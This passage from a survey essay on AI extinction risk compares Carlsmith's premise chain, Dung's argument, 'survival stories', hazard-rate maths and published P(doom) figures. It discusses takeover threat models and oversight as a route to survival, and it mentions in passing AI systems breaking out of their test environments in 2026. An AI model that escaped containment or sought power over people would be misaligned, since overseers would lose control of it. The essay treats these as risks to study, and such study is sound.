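| Benefit and harm to human growth | Lo and Zhao | Chosen |
| Mutual benefit, conflict and governance | Chakraborty | Chosen |

Lo and Zhao acknowledge this, writing that their thresholds are "theoretical conditions rather than quantitative forecasts" and that nobody has a record of the kind of failure they model, which wipes out every instance that people do not restore. If a cycle lasts between three months and a year, their 2% chance per cycle means one such failure every 12 to 50 years on average.

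The paper tested 400,000 random combinations of values drawn from illustrative ranges. The chance of failure ranged from 0.1% to 5%, and the share that humans need from 0.10 to 0.90. The tests assumed that AI could not repair itself and that people paid no bonuses. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of combinations, and enough to meet human needs in 2.4%. Making any one of four ranges more favourable raised the 2.4% to between 5.5% and 20.1%, and making all four more favourable raised it to 99.7%. A bonus of 20% of normal output raised the 2.4% to 36.4%. Self-repair equal to a tenth of human capacity removed all alignment in 95% of combinations. The results therefore depend almost entirely on numbers that nobody knows, and the 2.4% is not a probability of survival.

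Their limitations section also lists simplifications in the model's structure. The model usually assumes that AI lineages adjust immediately to whatever selection favours, though in some of their simulations this took 12 to 45 human generations. It leaves out the companies that choose which AIs to build, and it takes the effect of AI on human numbers as given instead of deriving it from production or consumption. The AIs in the model also do not plan, whereas a real AI might imitate helpfulness because it foresaw that people would reward it, or might influence the institutions that judge it.

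The model also has no carrying capacity, so when humans and AI coexist, both populations grow forever, which is impossible on one planet. It can represent competition for land and energy only through the harm parameter. The competition equations, by contrast, include limited resources but no service to humans.

Chakraborty describes the simulations as tests of a stylised model, not measurements of real societies. Measuring real societies would first require measurable definitions of trust and legitimacy. Many of the simulation results are also built into the equations, because Chakraborty wrote them so that governance reduces conflict and mutual benefit raises both sides.

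Measuring the remaining numbers would not settle whether AI would kill people. Both models start with some AI activity labelled as good for humans and some as harmful, so they fail Kovarik and colleagues' condition that a useful model must not take such concepts as basic. An AI that built a dam might supply a city with power but flood the valley where people grow the city's food. Someone would have to decide whether building the dam was aligned or self-directed before Lo and Zhao's formula could include it.

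## How probable extinction is, and whether small risks add up to certainty

Nobody has measured the quantities in the population models, so those models can't give a probability of extinction. Other writers estimate one by judgement. They usually split the question into steps, estimate the chance of each, and multiply those chances together. AI researchers often call the result P(doom), the probability of doom, though "doom" may mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or the ruin of civilisation.

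### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

The best-known example is Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which sets out six premises about the period up to 2070. It assigns each premise a probability, assuming that the earlier ones are true.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands power, and beats the best humans at tasks such as science or military strategy | 65% | 65% |
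| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that don't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

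The result, about 5%, is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which need not mean extinction. Carlsmith roughly defines such a catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity, so people could still be alive after all six steps. With low and high guesses for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to 40%, and Carlsmith's central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on mood. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised that estimate to more than 10%.

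Both figures are now out of date. The first two premises look much more likely to be true than they did in 2021, because companies sell AI agents that carry out long tasks, and AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for generations. If we set both premises to 100% and keep the other four unchanged, the product is about 10%. The other four may need changing too, since the systems that broke out of their test environments in 2026 are evidence about how well developers control what they build.

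The philosopher Leonard Dung has used a similar chain of premises to argue that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100. The first four are that people will be able to build an AI capable of this, that somebody will build one, that some such AIs will be misaligned, and that some of those will try to disempower humanity. The fifth, that the attempt will succeed, is almost true by definition, because Dung calls an AI "capable" of something only if it would succeed by trying. A sceptic who thinks people would defeat a hostile AI therefore has to reject the first premise rather than the fifth.

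Dung invites readers to supply their own probabilities. Someone who gives each of the four main premises 80% gets a 41% chance of disempowerment, and someone who gives each 60% gets 13%. Dung thinks extinction is the most likely form of disempowerment, since an AI that didn't need human labour would have little reason to keep people alive. Christiano and Greenblatt dispute the step from disempowerment to extinction, so a reader who agrees with them would put the chance of extinction well below the chance of disempowerment.

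### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the other end and ask how humanity might survive. (Goldstein is also the co-author of the proposal for AI rights.) They find four main ways:

- Technical plateau: scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make it so powerful.
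- Alignment: very powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: people reliably detect and disable any AI that has the goal of destroying humanity.

Doom requires all four stories to fail. This is like tossing up to four biased coins, where a single head saves everyone. Each percentage in the table is the chance that a story succeeds if the ones to its left have failed.

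| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist and the pessimist differ by a factor of nine in the probability they give each story, but by a factor of 6,561 in the probability they give doom. Cappelen and colleagues mistakenly apply the larger factor to the chance of survival, which is 99.99% for the optimist and 34% for the pessimist, a factor of about three. They also make an error about a "hesitant pessimist", who gives each story a probability between 5% and 25%. The chance of doom is then between 32% and 81%, but they give the lower figure as 24%.

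These slips don't undermine their main conclusion, that putting the risk below 5% requires a lot of confidence. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that one of the two plateaus will hold. To keep your estimate of doom below 5%, you must also think that alignment or oversight has more than a 75% chance of working if neither plateau holds. They think such confidence is hard to justify, because money and talent are pouring into AI, no country wants to stop first, AIs may compete with people for resources, and no safety method is perfectly reliable.

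The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman gives some support to the idea of a technical plateau in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). Klainerman accepts that AI has made striking advances in mathematics, but argues that present systems improve only towards objectives that people supply, and that no one has shown how such a process would invent new conceptual frameworks at an ever faster rate. Klainerman calls predictions that AGI will soon kill everyone irresponsible, but offers no probability. The argument is about runaway self-improvement, which extinction may not require. Cappelen and colleagues point out that millions of AIs at roughly human level, in charge of weapons and much of the economy, could also be a threat. A technical barrier that lasted thirty years would also do little to lower an estimate of extinction risk over thousands of years.

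That long period is one reason their figures look high. Another is that "doom" in the paper includes two outcomes besides extinction: a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so complete that people can no longer make meaningful choices. The chance of extinction alone must be lower, though the paper doesn't estimate by how much.

### Whether splitting the question biases the answer

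The arithmetic is the same whether one argues for doom directly or asks how humanity might survive. Someone who gives 90% to each of Dung's four main premises gets a 66% probability of doom, and so does someone who gives 10% to each survival story. Both methods multiply probabilities, so they share the same weaknesses.

One is dependence between the steps. Suppose the problem of powerful AI is equally likely to be mild or severe. If it is mild, each survival story has an 80% chance of succeeding, and if it is severe, each has a 20% chance. Taken alone, each story has a 50% chance, which suggests that doom has a chance of 6.25%. The correct figure is more than three times as high:

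½ × 0.2⁴ + ½ × 0.8⁴ ≈ 20.6%.

If the first story fails, its failure is evidence that the problem is severe, so the second has only a 32% chance of succeeding. If the second also fails, the third has a 24% chance, and if all three fail, the fourth has a 21% chance. Multiplying the corresponding chances of failure gives the right answer. Carlsmith and Cappelen et al. both ask for such conditional probabilities, but Carlsmith warns that people may find it hard to imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and so treat the steps as less connected than they are.

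The number of steps can also bias the result. People hesitate to call anything nearly certain, so each added premise tends to lower the product. Someone who never goes above 90% can get no more than 35% from ten premises and 12% from twenty, however good the evidence is. Someone who has no idea and says 50% every time gets 6% from four premises and 1.6% from six. Yudkowsky calls this error the "Multiple Stage Fallacy", and Carlsmith cites his discussion of it. Arguments that list survival stories are just as prone to it, because anyone who gives every story at least a 10% chance cuts the probability of doom by at least a tenth with each story they add.

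As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak reassurance, as Carlsmith partly admits, because he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six-premise version. Carlsmith's better defence is that a short argument can hide necessary steps. Someone asked directly for the chance of a takeover may forget that the AI has to be built, escape notice and win.

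Bates, in *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest, argues that averages mislead when the probability of each step is very uncertain. Suppose that each of four steps has a true probability of either 90% or 10%, and we think both equally likely. The average for each step is 50%, and the average product is 6.25%. But the product is below 1% in 11 of the 16 possible combinations, and the one combination in which every step is at 90% accounts for most of the average. Bates's own best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI was 1.6%, with the risk more likely than not below 3%.

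It may be true that we probably live in a world where the risk is small, but we don't know which world we live in. In the example, someone deciding whether to run the risk should therefore still use 6.25%, just as someone handed one of six revolvers, only one of them loaded, should not assume the gun is safe just because it is probably empty.

### An upper and a lower bound

In *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, a reply to the journal version of *AI Survival Stories*, Dung (2025) recommends using both methods because they err in opposite directions. Carlsmith's six premises are enough for a catastrophe, but a catastrophe could also happen in other ways, so multiplying their probabilities gives a lower bound on the risk. Doom requires all four survival stories to fail, but humanity might still survive in some fifth way, so multiplying their probabilities of failure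 gives an upper bound. If someone's lower bound is above their upper bound, at least one of their estimates is wrong.

Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AIs, most of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Adding a fifth story with a 20% chance would reduce the moderate optimist's estimate from 6.25% to 5%, and the pessimist's from 66% to 52%. Dung adds that a final "anything else" category would not solve the problem, because nobody can estimate the chance of scenarios they haven't thought of.

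Cappelen and colleagues accept in their response that they have an upper bound, but doubt that it is much too high. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, such as illness or a babysitter who cancels, the real reason will seldom be missing from your list. But we know those reasons from experience of many parties, and we have no experience of civilisations surviving or failing to survive AGI.

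They also suggest why many AIs might be safer than one. Suppose each superintelligence has a 10% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 10% chance. If there are many and they bargain instead of fighting, about 10% of them are aligned and can secure about 10% of the resources, which is plenty for people to live on. They add that the AIs might fight, that the misaligned ones might easily kill people anyway, and that alignment might make an AI weaker. The argument also assumes that each AI's chance of being aligned is independent of the others'. If all developers use the same flawed method, the share of aligned AIs may be zero.

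Lower bounds also leave out some routes to catastrophe. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* adds those in which people keep control of AGI, and finds the chance of existential catastrophe in those cases comparable to the chance when people lose control. If two independent routes each have a 5% chance, the chance of at least one happening is 9.75%. Both bounds are only as reliable as the guesses behind them, so together they can narrow the range only for someone who already trusts their own inputs.

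### When small risks become certain

Carlsmith's estimate stops at 2070. Over a longer period, even a small yearly risk might make extinction certain, and Yampolskiy relies on this to argue that doom is nearly certain. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Fridman asks how likely superintelligent AI is to destroy human civilisation within a hundred years, and Yampolskiy answers with his comparison to perpetual motion. He told Info-Tech that the chance of creating a "perpetual safety machine" is close to zero.

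The hazard rate is the chance of extinction in a given year for a humanity that has survived until then. If the rates in successive years are h₁, h₂, h₃ and so on, the chance of surviving n years is

(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − hₙ).

If the risk of extinction stays at 1% a year, the chance of surviving n years is 0.99ⁿ, which is 37% after a century and falls towards zero. But if the risk starts at 1% a year and declines smoothly, halving every decade, humanity has about an 87% chance of surviving for ever. The table compares four patterns that all start at 1% a year.

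| Yearly hazard | Survive 100 years | Survive 1,000 years | Survive for ever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 37% | 0.004% | 0 |
| 1/100, 1/101, 1/102 … | 50% | 9% | 0 |
| Halves every decade | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 1/10², 1/11², 1/12² … | 91% | 90% | 90% |

The second row shows that the hazard has to approach zero fast enough for the yearly hazards to have a finite sum. As long as no single year brings certain extinction, humanity has some chance of surviving for ever if the sum is finite, and none if it is infinite.

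If h is the hazard in a given year, 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). The chance of surviving forever is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, which is zero if the sum is infinite. If the sum is finite, the hazards after some year add up to less than a half. The chance of reaching that year is above zero, and the chance of dying out after it is less than a half, so the chance of surviving forever is above zero.

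Any constant risk of extinction that never ends makes extinction certain eventually, whether it comes from AI or asteroids. This is true even of a risk of one in a million a year, although extinction would then take a million years on average. We therefore learn nothing about AI from this result without an estimate of its yearly risk.

Yampolskiy has put the probability of doom at between 99.9% and 99.999999%. At a constant risk of 1% a year, the probability of extinction would take almost 700 years to reach 99.9%. To reach it within Fridman's hundred years, the yearly risk would have to be about 6.7%. Small risks can't add up to even 99.9% in that time, so Yampolskiy's estimate requires a large yearly risk, which depends on his claims about uncontrollability. Those claims aren't enough to establish a probability that high, because an AI that nobody can control might still leave people alive.

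### What could make the hazard fall

The sum could easily be finite if the danger is limited to a transition period. MIRI worries mainly about the first AI strong enough to take over. If people aligned that AI, and it stopped anybody from building a dangerous rival, the hazard might fall close to zero soon afterwards. Dung writes that for this to happen, alignment would have to be fairly easy, lessons from weaker systems would have to carry over to stronger ones, the first developer would have to care about safety, and the aligned AI would have to be able to stop all the others. Dung thinks it relatively unlikely that all of these conditions will hold. A worldwide ban could also reduce the hazard, but only while it lasted.

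Cappelen and colleagues expect the danger to keep returning. New abilities arrive irregularly, and some will temporarily outpace existing safety methods, so dangerous episodes accumulate even if AI is almost perfectly safe in between. Whenever developers achieve safety, they are tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power. This plausibly describes how companies behave, but the conclusion that AI would ultimately destroy humanity follows only if the risks of the episodes add up to infinity. If every episode carries a 10% risk, the chance of survival is below 10% after 22 of them. If the first carries a 10% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, humanity has an 81% chance of surviving all of them, even if there are infinitely many.

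The hazard could also rise. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk (2024)* contrasts a sudden takeover with an accumulation of smaller harms from AI, which weaken economies and political institutions until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. A constant hazard of 0.1% a year leaves a 90% chance of surviving a century, but if the hazard starts at 0.1% and doubles every 20 years, the chance falls to 41%.

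Nobody knows which of these patterns is right, which is a reason to avoid claims of certainty. If you are 80% sure that the hazard will stay at 1% forever, and give a 20% chance to its halving every decade, the long-run chance of survival is about 17%. To be 99.999999% sure of extinction, you would have to be almost completely sure that nothing will ever bring the hazard down.

### Current estimates

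Published estimates differ in the outcomes and years they cover. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% covers only extinction and only the next ten years. *Tom's Hardware*'s "More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'" reports it as the chance that AI "could" kill everyone, which is unfortunate because a 10% chance that AI will be able to kill everyone is much less alarming than a 10% chance that it will do so. Other news reports gave the figure as the chance of AI "killing all humans".

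Several other people gave figures that autumn. The founder of 15.ai, a speech-synthesis website, put the chance of AI making humans extinct by 2100 at under 1%, expecting that people will always find ways to intervene. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Britain's AI Safety Institute, put the chance of doom at 50% if somebody creates superintelligence. Aaronson gave 5% to 50%.

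In 2023, the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers about the next 100 years. The 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked both specialists and superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Source | Estimate | Outcome | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger, 2026 | Above 10% | Extinction | Ten years |
| Founder of 15.ai, 2026 | Under 1% | Extinction | To 2100 |
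| Irving, 2026 | 50% | "Doom", if superintelligence is created | Open |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Median 5%, mean 14.4% | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 100 years |
| Tournament specialists, 2022 | Median 3% | Extinction by AI | To 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | Median 0.38% | Extinction by AI | To 2100 |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | Above 10% | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | To 2070 |

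Hubinger's figure is more extreme than it looks beside the others. A 10% risk over ten years is about 1% a year, which over a century would give a 65% chance of extinction. The researchers' median of 5% over a century is about 0.05% a year, a twentieth of Hubinger's rate, and it includes disempowerment as well as extinction. But Hubinger may expect most of the danger to fall in the next decade, in which case it is a mistake to extend the rate to a century.

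Even one person's estimate can depend on how the outcome is defined. In 2023 Christiano gave about a 50% chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI, but only about a 20% chance that most people would die in that time. Headlines reported the 50% as the chance of "doom".

The researchers' mean differs from their median because a minority gave very high answers. People also do not choose their field at random, and Carlsmith acknowledges that most of the people he discusses the subject with already worry about it. Cappelen and colleagues write that their estimates fit well with industry surveys, but this is slight support, since the respondents had no better data than Cappelen's group did.

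### Whether to calculate at all

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström thinks extinction is the default outcome if people build superintelligence in the near future. A reader of his blog asked for a calculation that would justify a risk above 10%. Häggström replied that he could easily improvise one but would not. He said a calculation in a scientific argument either provides insight that would be hard to get otherwise or serves as "a kind of decoration" that gives the argument undeserved precision and prestige. He judged the subject too uncertain and unfamiliar for a calculation to provide such insight, and said his professional ethics ruled out using one as decoration. He also warned the reader not to conclude that the risk must be low.

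The reader answered that without a calculation, nobody can check the claim or update it as evidence comes in. Häggström had conceded that a calculation might improve people's understanding, even though the choice of model and inputs would be subjective. He had also written that assuming a risk as small as 20% takes a great deal of wishful thinking. That is already a claim about a number, so he has to defend it even if declining to calculate spares him false precision.

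Carlsmith publishes numbers because phrases such as "significant risk" make it hard to see where people disagree. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* turns Carlsmith's premises into an explicit probability model and argues that such models also help people estimate how much a policy would reduce the risk. Cappelen and colleagues compare their method to Fermi estimation, which estimates an unknown quantity, such as the number of piano tuners in a city, by breaking it into parts that are easier to guess. That works for piano tuners because we know roughly how many people live in a city and how often a piano needs tuning. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how often attempts to align a superintelligence succeed.

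Häggström's objection is therefore strong against anyone who presents 5% or 66% as a measurement, but much weaker against using the same arithmetic to check whether a person's beliefs are consistent. For example, it is a mistake to give the two plateaus an 80% chance, think that alignment and oversight would probably both fail without them, and still put the total risk at 1%. A calculation is the easiest way to find that mistake.
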